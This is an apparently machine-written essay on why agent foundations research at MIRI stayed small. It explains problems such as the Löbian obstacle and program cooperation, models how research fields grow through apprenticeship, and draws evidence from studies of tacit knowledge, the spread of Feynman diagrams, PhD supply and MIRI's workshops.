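# Why agent foundations research stayed small: mentors, training programmes and hard problems at MIRI and similar groups

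## Agent foundations and the small group that worked on it

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how idealised agents reason, make decisions and preserve their goals, meant to clarify how to make advanced AI safe. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An idealised agent lacks some of the limits of real ones (it may have unlimited computing time, for example), which makes the principles easier to see. Researchers work mostly with logic, probability theory and decision theory, and they produce definitions, theorems and open problems. The field is part of conceptual alignment research. Alignment is the effort to get AI systems to pursue the ends their makers intend, and conceptual work on it uses argument, definition and proof rather than experiments on existing AI models.

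The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the main home of agent foundations research from 2013. It ran workshops and summer fellowships to find people who could do the work. The group still stayed small, and MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. Weighing the several possible explanations requires some idea of what the work is like.

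### What the field tries to find out

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), written by two MIRI researchers, was the fullest early statement of the programme. It covers how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent will help its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the problems that a researcher could start on at once concerned reliability, and the paper groups these into four topics.

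Decision theory is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose a deterministic program plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, which makes defection the better choice. But the copy runs the same code, so it must make the same move as the program. A sound method would have to work out what would follow if the program cooperated, even though its code already determines its move, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such hypotheticals. The problem is harder still when the opponent is a near-copy, written in another programming language or making the same move only 98% of the time.

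Logical uncertainty concerns a reasoner who knows exactly how a complicated machine works but cannot tell where a ball dropped into it will come out, because the deduction is too long. Standard probability theory cannot describe such a reasoner, because it assumes that anyone who knows the premises knows all their consequences. Realistic world-models, another topic, starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction, which describes a predictor outside the world it observes. The theory does not carry over to real agents, because they are part of the world they observe. The remaining topic, Vingean reflection, concerns how an agent can reason about another agent smarter than itself.

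Soares and Fallenstein justified working on proofs, rather than only building and testing systems, by pointing to an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. A search algorithm set to evolve an oscillator turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have found that solution. A system far more capable than its designers could find stranger solutions after passing every test, so Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a formal understanding, meaning a precise statement of the problem the system is to solve and an explanation of why this system should solve it. They argued that the problem can be stated before the system exists, although the explanation has to wait until it does.

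Agent foundations researchers took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess by itself, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly, by searching the whole tree of possible moves and working backwards. No computer could carry out that search, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Agent foundations research was meant to provide a similar description of the ideal method for general intelligence.

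MIRI released the agenda in December 2014 and introduced the name "agent foundations" when it retitled the document in July 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda about machine learning, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The label then covered everything in the document, including corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction) and the learning of human values, according to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, an entry in a personal wiki. The field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers do not yet agree on the right problems, concepts or standards of success. *Our research agenda*, from a newer group called Dovetail, still lists helping to "form the paradigm for agent foundations" among its aims.

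### One problem in detail: the Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program, the parent, takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the parent's goal or changes nothing that matters. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. One action open to the parent is to build a successor, the child, which is faster and more inventive but has the same goal, the same rule and the same T. The parent cannot approve the child, at least in any straightforward way, even though it ought to be able to.

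The parent cannot check the child's future decisions one by one, because if it could foresee them all, the child would be no smarter than the parent. It has to argue in general terms. By reading the child's code, it can establish that the child acts only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that the child's actions are safe, it also needs the premise that whatever T proves safe really is safe. This premise looks like a formality, since the parent relies on T for everything it does.

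T cannot prove the missing premise for every action. The logician Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that if T proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P. T can therefore prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only where it can prove P anyway. If the parent could prove that premise for every action, it could prove every action safe, including the ones that wreck its goal.

The argument is short enough to give in full. Write □P for "T proves P", and assume that T proves □P → P. By a standard technique for building self-referring sentences there is a sentence L that T can show to be equivalent to □L → P. In effect L reads "if T proves me, then P". Now T can reason as follows:

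1. Suppose □L, that is, T proves L.
2. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, T also proves □L → P.
3. Whenever T proves something, T can prove that it does, because checking a proof is mechanical. So T proves □L.
4. From □L → P and □L, T proves P. The supposition □L has therefore led to □P.
5. By assumption □P → P. Hence □L → P, with no supposition left over.
6. But □L → P is just L, so T has now proved L.
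7. T can then prove □L, and with □L → P it arrives at P.

Substituting "0 = 1" for P gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

An obvious fix is to give the parent a stronger system, T plus an axiom that T is reliable. The parent can then trust a child that uses T. But the child can trust only a grandchild that uses a weaker system, and so on. A parent that starts a hundred levels up can have about a hundred generations of trusted descendants. Starting at an infinite level does not help either, because the levels behave like the ordinal numbers, in which every descending sequence ends after finitely many steps. Each generation is also weaker at mathematics than the one before, although the machines are supposed to be improving themselves.

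*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, set the problem for the field. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents much like itself. They found technical ways around the obstacle to building such agents, but these had drawbacks. In one, each system in an endless series trusts the next, on a condition that holds at every stage but that the system cannot prove holds at all of them. An agent of this kind based on Peano arithmetic may come to believe that the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. The other construction uses an unknown number that falls by one with each generation. An outside observer can see that the number can be arbitrarily large, but it is hard to say what it would mean to the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the underlying puzzles as "only partially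 addressed".

Weaver (2013) took another approach in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adding to arithmetic a notion of assertibility that lets a system in effect affirm its own soundness. For a machine that rewrites itself, he suggested letting the new agent think but not act, which might amount to limiting which parts of its code the machine may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the agents, so that they do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in the resulting logic.

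The most recent attempt, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), uses probability instead of proof. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents who reason with probabilities, although Soares and Fallenstein had cautioned a decade earlier that many of the same difficulties carried over into early probabilistic logics. Demski and colleagues proved, for instance, that an agent which chooses its entire policy in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its payoff depends only on how it behaves. They found this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once has no later self to trust. They call their results sketches and expect practical advice to be a long way off. Not everyone in the field agrees that the obstacle deserves the effort. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, a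 post about continuing this line of work, one reader preferred to assume that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed, saying that full self-improvement adds a good deal of difficulty.

### What a newcomer has to learn

A good mathematics undergraduate could follow every step of Löb's proof, and the published entry requirements were at about that level. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares recommended set theory, computability and logic, and probability, with selected chapters of a textbook for each. He said readers should also know the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which any agent whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms acts as though it were maximising a utility function. He then advised them to pick one topic and study it in depth. For decision theory this meant game theory and provability logic (the logic of the □ above), then a dozen or so papers and blog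 posts. Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, later gave shorter advice, which was to learn enough mathematics to understand all the fixed point theorems.

The original *MIRI research guide*, which Soares posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2014, treated knowledge of current AI as optional, and readers objected. A hobbyist programmer told him that theory written without knowledge of the compromises in real AI programs was worthless. Soares gave the example of Shannon, who had not needed to know about the chess programs of 1950. Another commenter replied that Shannon did at least know the rules of chess, and that a theorist who ignores practice may refine a framework that practitioners have already found to be flawed. Soares agreed that computer science was necessary but said that AI textbooks of the time mostly taught heuristics for narrow systems. The later version of the guide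 recommends courses in AI and machine learning.

The textbooks prepare a reader to understand the problems, but contributing takes more. Soares described two usual ways to join the team. People either attended a MIRI workshop and built a relationship in person, or made progress on an open problem alone and reported it. For the open problems, the guide referred readers to an online research forum, warning that its posts could be "quite opaque" because researchers wrote them for others who already shared their context. MIRI updated the guide only lightly after 2015, while its researchers moved on to new frameworks. A student in 2021 could work through the whole list and still need somebody to explain what the team was currently doing and why.

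### MIRI and its senior core

MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and spent much of its effort in its first dozen years on essays, conferences and public outreach. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its turn to mathematical research to 2013. In July 2016 MIRI announced that about half of its research time would go to the machine learning agenda, which it later cancelled. From 2017 it took up new directions that involved a good deal of software engineering, and in 2018 it stopped publishing most of its research by default. MIRI (2024) told its donors that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023 after concluding that the research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It closed the agent foundations team in 2024.

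For growth, the number of people on the payroll matters less than the number of independent researchers and the size of the senior core. An independent researcher here means someone who chooses worthwhile problems and makes progress on them without a senior person's direction, whoever pays the salary. The senior core is the few independent researchers in a group who can train others.

In 2014 the core group very likely had no more than three people. When a reader of the *MIRI research guide* asked why MIRI did not pursue several approaches at once, Soares replied that "there are currently only three of us". Judging by the agenda and its supporting papers, he probably meant himself, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. Their only other co-author on those papers, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford.

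MIRI's research team grew after 2014, but it never had many senior members. Who was on the team in this period is easier to establish than how many people it had. *New paper* (2016) reported that the team had "grown considerably" since the first agenda. By then it included Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It also included Jessica Taylor, who led the machine learning agenda, and Patrick LaVictoire, who had developed a framework for studying agents that reason about each other's proofs. Taylor and LaVictoire left in 2017, and according to Issawiki, the machine learning agenda ended with their departure. That agenda had been meant to take half of the team's research time. Garrabrant stayed and wrote *Embedded Agency* (2018) with Abram Demski, which became the standard introduction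 to the field. The two of them were still central to MIRI's agent foundations work at the start of 2024.

### The competing explanations

One explanation is that there were too few mentors. On this view, people learn such research as apprentices to a senior researcher over months or years, because so much of it is judgement about which definitions are worth trying. Intake is then limited by mentor capacity, the number of apprentices that senior researchers can supervise properly at one time, however many people apply. A group will shrink if each senior researcher trains less than one successor on average. If this explanation is right, some capable people should have wanted supervision and been unable to get it, and those who did get it should have become independent at a reasonable rate.

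The other main explanation is that the problems were too hard. A good mentor can pass on technique and taste, but in a pre-paradigmatic field even the mentor may not know what a solution would look like. If so, both well-supervised apprentices and senior people should stall, and extra training places should yield few extra researchers. Self-starters, who become independent researchers without an apprenticeship, should also be rare, though a shortage of mentors alone would not make them rare.

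The shortage of mentors could be a cause of the field's small size or a symptom of its difficulty. It is hard to tell which, because few people can teach a problem that takes a decade to understand.

Secrecy and a lack of money are possible rival explanations for why the field stayed small. After 2018, MIRI kept much of its work internal by default, which left outsiders less to learn from and build on. MIRI's own funding was substantial, though. Timelines Wiki records Open Philanthropy grants of $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI reports spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and in late 2024 it had reserves for just over two more years. But these figures cover the whole organisation and give little indication of what a researcher elsewhere could raise.

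People who could have done the work may also have preferred to do something else. MIRI itself encouraged some people to do other work. In March 2019 it changed the advice at the top of its research guide, telling readers with a background in computer science or software engineering to apply to its AI risk workshops and to work for it as engineers, and adding that they needed no prior familiarity with its research.

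## How a research field grows through apprenticeship

A small research group grows when its senior members train new people or when people arrive already able to work on their own, and it shrinks when members leave. Writing these flows as an equation makes it clearer what the mentor and difficulty explanations must each assume, and what evidence could distinguish them.

### A model of growth

Let S be the number of senior researchers. Suppose that each of them supervises m apprentices at a time and that an apprenticeship takes T years. Each senior researcher then brings m/T apprentices a year to the end of their training. If a share p of those apprentices become independent, each senior researcher adds mp/T new researchers a year. A fraction a of the senior researchers leave each year, because they retire, change field or run out of money. Finally, i self-starters arrive each year, including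 anyone who turns up at a workshop already able to do the work. The size of the group then changes at the rate

dS/dt = (mp/T − a)S + i

The reproduction number follows from the same quantities. If a tenth of the senior researchers leave each year, the average stay is ten years, and in general it is 1/a years. Someone who trains mp/T successors a year for 1/a years trains this many in total:

R = mp/(Ta)

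Substituting R turns the growth equation into dS/dt = a(R − 1)S + i. When R is above 1, the group grows exponentially even without self-starters. When R is below 1, the group cannot replace itself and dies out unless self-starters keep arriving. If they do, it settles at a size of i/(a(1 − R)), where arrivals balance departures.

The numbers in this example keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for MIRI or any other group. Suppose each senior researcher supervises one apprentice at a time (m = 1) for three years (T = 3), one apprentice in five becomes independent (p = 0.2), and a tenth of the senior researchers leave each year (a = 0.1). Over a ten-year stay, a senior researcher trains 3.3 apprentices, of whom 0.67 become independent, so R is 0.67. If a self-starter arrives every five years (i = 0.2), the group settles at six people. At that size, 0.6 people leave each year, while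 apprenticeship supplies 0.4 and self-starters supply 0.2.

Apprenticeship triples the size of this group, although it cannot sustain the group by itself. Without apprentices, the same supply of self-starters would support only two people. Each self-starter trains 0.67 successors on average, who train 0.67 successors each, and so on, so each self-starter eventually accounts for three people, including themselves (1 + 0.67 + 0.44 + ... ≈ 3).

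If each senior researcher takes two apprentices instead of one, R rises to 1.33 and the group no longer settles at any size. But the change takes a long time to show. After ten years, a group that starts with three people has 3.9 on the original numbers and 6.6 on the new ones, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

The equation leaves out several things that would matter in practice. Apprentices take years to finish, so growth is slower than the equation implies. With two apprentices per mentor and no self-starters, a three-year delay lengthens the doubling time from about 21 years to about 29, although the threshold stays at R = 1. Some independent researchers never train anyone, and if only half of independent researchers do, R falls by half. Supervision also takes time from research, and the best potential mentors are often those whose research time is most valuable. The values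 of m and p are also linked. A mentor who takes a second apprentice may give each of them half as much attention, and if p then drops from 0.2 to 0.1, R does not change.

### Why headcounts cannot settle the question

Doubling p to 0.4, with one apprentice per mentor, also gives a reproduction number of 1.33, as does halving the length of training or the rate at which people leave. The size of a group over time depends only on the combination of these quantities, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the group stayed small because each mentor could take only one apprentice or because most apprentices didn't succeed.

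A shortage of mentors corresponds to a low m. Hard problems would most directly lower p, but they could also lengthen training, discourage senior researchers into leaving and reduce the number of self-starters. Difficulty can therefore explain almost any pattern of slow growth, so the explanation is hard to refute.

One weakness of the mentor explanation is that every new field starts with few mentors. If R is above 1, each generation of mentors is larger than the one before, so the shortage eventually ends. Anyone who thinks a lack of mentors kept a field small for good has to explain why each mentor trained so few successors, or argue that the field did not have enough time to grow.

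Counting successes among trainees is better than counting staff, but it is still not enough when the numbers are this small. Three senior researchers with one apprentice each will finish training about ten people in a decade. Even if p were really 0.4, an observer would have roughly a one in six chance of seeing two successes or fewer among the ten, and would then probably conclude that p was 0.2.

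Other kinds of evidence would do more to tell scarce mentors from hard problems:

- Good candidates whom the group turned away because nobody could supervise them, ideally people whose later work shows that they were good. Their absence is weaker evidence, since few people apply for places that they know are not there.
- The success rate of trainees who had plenty of a good mentor's time. A low rate would point to hard problems, though poor selection of trainees would look much the same.
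- The senior researchers' own rate of progress. They have already had whatever training they needed, so a lack of mentors cannot be what holds them back. Heavy teaching duties could slow them down, but only if they were in fact teaching a lot.
- How people fare after they leave. When someone who got nowhere in the field does strong research in a neighbouring one, lack of ability is an unlikely reason for the earlier failure. Better pay or equipment in the new job could still account for part of the difference.

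MIRI's history offers some evidence on each of these. How to interpret it depends on what is normal in other sciences, where researchers have studied how skills pass from one person to another and what happens when the teachers disappear.

### What laser builders could not learn from papers

The case for apprenticeship rests on tacit knowledge, an idea Collins (2001) traces to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Tacit knowledge is what scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not written down, and perhaps could not. If research skill is largely tacit, even excellent reading lists and open-problem pages will produce few researchers.

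In a well-known study, *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking at each for the names of others. To check the list, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and the literature, and he found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

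Nobody he spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, often repeatedly, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory. Four of the twelve links through which the technique spread involved a person moving for a long period.

The details missing from the papers could be quite mundane. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described builders who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally stood a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser did not work. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Often the experts did not know which details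 mattered either. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory tried to do this and found it impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins also found limited mentor capacity, though he did not use the term. One of the laser's inventors told him that he had travelled 86,000 miles in a year to speak at conferences and give lectures, which halted his development programme for that year. The British government laboratory that most newcomers turned to for help became harder to approach as enquiries increased. Even though the device was cheap and demonstrably worked, the few experts could not keep up with the people who wanted to learn from them.

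The study is weaker evidence about what writing can achieve in principle, because the laboratories were competing and deliberately left some of the gaps in their papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists admitted to answering visitors' questions without volunteering anything useful. A field whose members wanted to be understood could presumably do better on paper. Agent foundations researchers had less reason to hold back when they were publishing openly, before 2018, but outsiders still found their online forum hard to follow.

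Collins thought this carried over to theory. He pointed out that even algebra depends on rules that no textbook states, such as when an x in one equation means the same as an x in another. But he studied experimenters because their knowledge is easier to see in what they do, and he wrote that he did not know how to observe the same process among theorists.

### How Feynman diagrams spread among theorists

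Historians have good records of how one theoretical technique, the Feynman diagram, spread. Physicists use these drawings of particle interactions to organise long calculations in quantum theory. Some of these calculations involve nearly a thousand terms, and before the late 1940s nobody had a reliable way to keep track of them. The historian and physicist David Kaiser used letters, preprints, lecture notes and interviews to work out, author by author, who had learned the diagrams from whom in the United States and Britain between 1949 and 1954. He and two colleagues did similar work on Japan and the Soviet Union.

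Kaiser and his co-authors found much the same pattern as Collins. Across all three countries, they knew of only one case in which a few physicists had learned the diagrams well enough from articles or textbooks alone. Almost everyone else had repeated contact with people who already used them. More than 80% of the early users in each country were graduate students or postdocs when they started, and older physicists mostly did not retrain. This example is much closer to agent foundations than laser building is, because the work was pencil-and-paper theory and the published papers were available to read.

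*The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005), which Kaiser co-wrote, then fitted epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams. The team went page by page through each country's main physics journal, from 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union, and counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams. A citation search would have misled them, because early authors often cited Feynman without using his method and later ones used it without citing him.

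Their simplest model has the same structure as the growth equation above. Each user passes the technique on at one yearly rate and gives it up at another. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the basic reproduction number, which is the number of people who learn the technique from a typical user in a community where nobody else knows it. Their more elaborate models add a period of learning before a person first uses the diagrams, and then a class of sceptics who compete for the same recruits. The mean estimates were as follows.

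| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning period | 6.8 | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Learning period | 23.2 | 105.4 | 55.9 |
| Learning period and sceptics | 15.0 | 65.2 | 25.1 |

All of these are far above 1, but the exact figures deserve little trust because they change several-fold from one model to the next. They are high mainly because in the models physicists pass the diagrams on for decades, which six or eight years of data cannot confirm. In both of the more elaborate models, the best fit to the American data puts the working life of the idea at 40 years, the maximum that Bettencourt and colleagues allowed. Feynman himself had largely moved on to superfluidity by 1953. It is much safer to conclude that the number was above 1. In the simplest model, an American user passed the technique to about two people every three years, so five years of activity would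 give a reproduction number of about 3.

Japan ranked highest in every model, although it had much less money than the United States and fewer physicists ready to learn the diagrams. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to organisation. Japanese theorists set up an Elementary Particle Theory Group with its own newsletter in 1948, and a rapidly expanding university system let young physicists start new groups and visit one another. In the growth model, a community can raise m by arranging for learners to meet mentors more often, even if the mentors are no better.

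The diagrams reached the Soviet Union late, partly because the Cold War had cut off informal contact with American physicists just before Feynman introduced them. Adoption picked up only after long visits became possible from 1955. The leading theorist Lev Landau had also kept the diagrams out of his Moscow seminar in the early 1950s, telling one interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. Sceptics like Landau matter in the equations because a person who takes up a rival approach can no longer be recruited, so competition slows the spread of an idea as vaccination slows a disease. Agent foundations would spread more slowly in the same way if capable people chose other kinds of alignment work.

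Agent foundations differs from the Feynman diagram and laser cases because it is pre-paradigmatic, and nobody has yet been able to check a mentor's judgement against results. Feynman diagrams made possible calculations that had defeated physicists since the 1930s, and a student who used them wrongly could discover the mistake. The laser builders could tell whether they had succeeded by whether the laser operated. These cases suggest that personal contact is close to necessary for passing on a research skill, but they don't show that it is enough when a field has no working method to teach.

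### How many students a professor trains

In universities, where mentors are plentiful, PhD graduates outnumber academic posts. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) applies the idea of a reproduction number to academic careers. It calculates that an engineering professor in the United States graduates an average of 7.8 PhDs over a career. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of those graduates can take the professor's place, so only 12.8% of PhD graduates can get an academic post. For biomedical fields, *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) estimates one tenure-track position for every 6.3 graduates.

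These figures count everyone who finishes the degree, whether or not they can do independent research. They therefore correspond to m/(Ta), without p, and are not reproduction numbers in the sense used for agent foundations. The equivalent figure in the illustrative example is 3.3 apprentices per career, less than half the 7.8 for an engineering professor. A group can be much more selective at the higher figure, because it keeps its size if one in eight trainees becomes independent, rather than three in ten.

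The number of graduates per position also varies widely by discipline. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports figures for 2006 to 2021 ranging from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering. The overall figure for engineering rose from 2006 and then stayed roughly level from 2015 to 2021. Most of these disciplines have enough mentors and students but are limited by the number of posts.

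A field can therefore stop growing for reasons unrelated to teaching or the difficulty of its problems. Larson and colleagues derived the 12.8% from the number of vacancies, so it doesn't measure how many engineering graduates were capable of becoming professors. A low rate of entry into agent foundations is evidence of hard problems only if there were jobs for the people who might have entered.

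### What happened to students who lost their professors

None of the studies discussed so far isolates the effect of a good mentor. Strong students seek out strong departments, so their later success may owe little to their teachers. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoids this problem by studying the dismissal of professors in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934 the law had removed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3%. These 41 had produced almost 47% of the profession's output between 1925 and 1932, with each paper weighted by its later citations.

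Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors to the dismissals and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while many departments lost nobody. Universities took years to fill most of the vacancies, and most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated and could hardly go on supervising from abroad. Waldinger studied all 690 people who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compared how outcomes changed in departments that the dismissals had damaged with how they changed elsewhere. Because he compared changes over time, a department's lasting advantages, such as Göttingen's reputation, do not distort the result.

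The effects were large. He measured a department's quality by the average citation record of its professors. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points (the average for all students was 24%), of becoming a full professor by 10 points (the average was about 19%), and of ever being cited by 16 points (the average was 30%).

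In the growth model, an effect of this size could decide whether a group survives. If better mentors raised p from 0.2 to 0.3 in the illustrative example, R would rise from 0.67 to 1. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the students of highly cited professors suffered most, and Waldinger ruled out the explanation that the harm came only from having more students per remaining teacher. He concluded that countries should concentrate large PhD programmes in a few excellent universities. For a small field, this suggests that giving a strong mentor one more apprentice may do less harm than assigning the apprentice to a weak one. There must be a limit to how many apprentices a strong mentor can take before this stops being true, but lecture-based German departments are not a good guide to that limit in a group of three people.

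Waldinger measured the decline of whole departments, not just the loss of a student's own supervisor. A student in Göttingen after 1933 also lost seminars, contacts and well-known professors who could write recommendations. Some of the effect on careers may therefore reflect worse access to jobs rather than worse training. This objection applies less to the results for publications and citations, though connections can help there too.

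His data also give a sense of an ordinary success rate. Even in a golden age of German mathematics, only 25% of PhD graduates from the ten best departments became full professors, compared with 12% from the others. Becoming a professor is harder than becoming an independent researcher, and the number of chairs limited how many could do it. Still, if only one in five well-supervised apprentices in agent foundations became independent, that alone would not prove that the field's problems were unusually hard.

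The senior researchers' own progress is more informative. A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same dismissals to examine the professors who kept their posts. Losing good colleagues in their own department did not make them less productive, although it had hurt the PhD students badly. The quality of their co-authors did affect them, wherever those co-authors worked. Established researchers seem able to manage without a strong department because they already belong to a wider network. If senior people in a small field stall, then, the small size of their local group is a weak explanation. A lack of good collaborators anywhere might be a better one, since a field with only a handful of independent researchers in the world offers very few.

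## Research workshops and local study groups

At the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher, and four other employees ran the organisation, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. One researcher can supervise very few apprentices, so MIRI needed people who could already do much of the work, and it looked for them mainly through workshops. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 workshops between November 2012 and July 2018, all but one in Berkeley.

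Nine of MIRI's workshops formed a series called Logic, Probability, and Reflection. MIRI invited between four and 13 people to each, and they lasted from a weekend to three weeks. From May to August 2015 it ran six three-day introductory workshops on topics from its research agenda. Four more, in 2016 and 2017, were for people with a background in machine learning. Another four took place during a 2016 colloquium series, alongside lectures and working groups. The remaining four covered type theory, agent foundations for newcomers, and (twice) the common ground between MIRI's research and other approaches to alignment. *July 2015 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2015) announced a three-year grant of $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute, part of which was to pay for three workshops.

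### Applicants and aims

MIRI wanted the workshops to identify people it should hire, introduce more researchers to its problems, and make progress on those problems. It relied heavily on the workshops for hiring. When MIRI (2014) announced its first research hires from the series, it told anyone who wanted to join the team to apply for a workshop.

MIRI received 227 workshop applications between June 2013, when the application form went online, and the end of that year, not counting spam and people who clearly could not do mathematical research. It had judged 60 of the applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Of the 60, 23 had already attended a workshop, and MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of those 23.

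The 37 promising applicants who had not yet attended are only weak evidence of unmet demand. Some may have come later or been unable to travel, and a week at a workshop is much less than an apprenticeship. MIRI's own complaint was that attendees lacked experience. Of the 35 researchers who attended in 2013, 15 had a PhD, three held a faculty post as an assistant professor or above, and almost all were under 30. MIRI wanted older researchers who would know the related results and how to write a paper for peer review.

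Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on its open problems, which the participants then worked on together. At the first workshop, in November 2012, four people spent a week on the Löbian obstacle and found a partial way around Tarski's theorem, which says that a consistent formal system cannot define truth for its own sentences. They showed that a system could instead assign probabilities to its own sentences and describe those probabilities almost accurately. In July 2013 eight people made slower progress. Their main result was that a method that learns every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" may end up giving zero probability to some true statements of a more complicated form. The December 2013 workshop led to seven short technical reports, as MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) records.

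In its review of 2013, MIRI concluded that the workshops had led to less independent work afterwards than it had hoped. Strong researchers often told MIRI that its problems were not formal enough, or would take too much effort to understand. MIRI also found that people who treated a problem as ordinary mathematics could spend all day on a closely related problem without helping the theory. The people who contributed most had the purpose of the research in mind, so there were fewer likely recruits than good mathematicians.

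### Three weeks in April 2013

The longest workshop brought 12 people together for three weeks in April 2013, although only five could stay the whole time. MIRI had them work on as many open problems as possible, partly to find out which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute. They made the most progress on the probabilistic treatment of truth from the previous workshop, Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle (which uses an unknown number that falls by one in each generation), and work that became the paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

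The paper is about whether programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even when they are not copies of one another. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two differently written FairBots meet, the outcome is not obvious, because what each one does depends on a proof about the other. They might both fail to find a proof and defect.

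Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. By their construction, A is equivalent to □B, and B is equivalent to □A. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the formal system proves "A and B".
2. It then proves A, and it proves B.
3. Since it proves B, the first FairBot cooperates, so A is true. Since it proves A, the second cooperates, so B is true.
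4. So if the system proves "A and B", then A and B are true, and the system can itself prove this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Both programs find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

The theorem that prevents a parent program from trusting its successor here guarantees cooperation between two programs with no history together.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, though it would do better by defecting. PrudentBot, the best-known program in the paper, fixes this weakness by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, it may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots but defects against the unconditional cooperator.

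Only part of this came from the workshop. *Robust Cooperation* (MIRI, 2014) traces the result back to December 2011, when Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posted a formal model of a new decision theory that he had worked out with Vladimir Nesov, a graduate student in Moscow. In February 2012 Nisan Stiennon, a graduate student at Stanford, applied it to cooperation. That April LaVictoire, then a mathematics postdoc in Madison, Wisconsin, tried to formalise a related theory of Yudkowsky's and posted his attempt, which got little reaction. When he came to California for a CFAR workshop in July, he sought out Yudkowsky, Stiennon, Christiano and others to discuss it, and their response encouraged him to continue. In August Slepnev pointed out that the attempt had a fatal flaw. LaVictoire repaired it in September, but in October he found that it failed a standard of optimality he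 had proposed himself.

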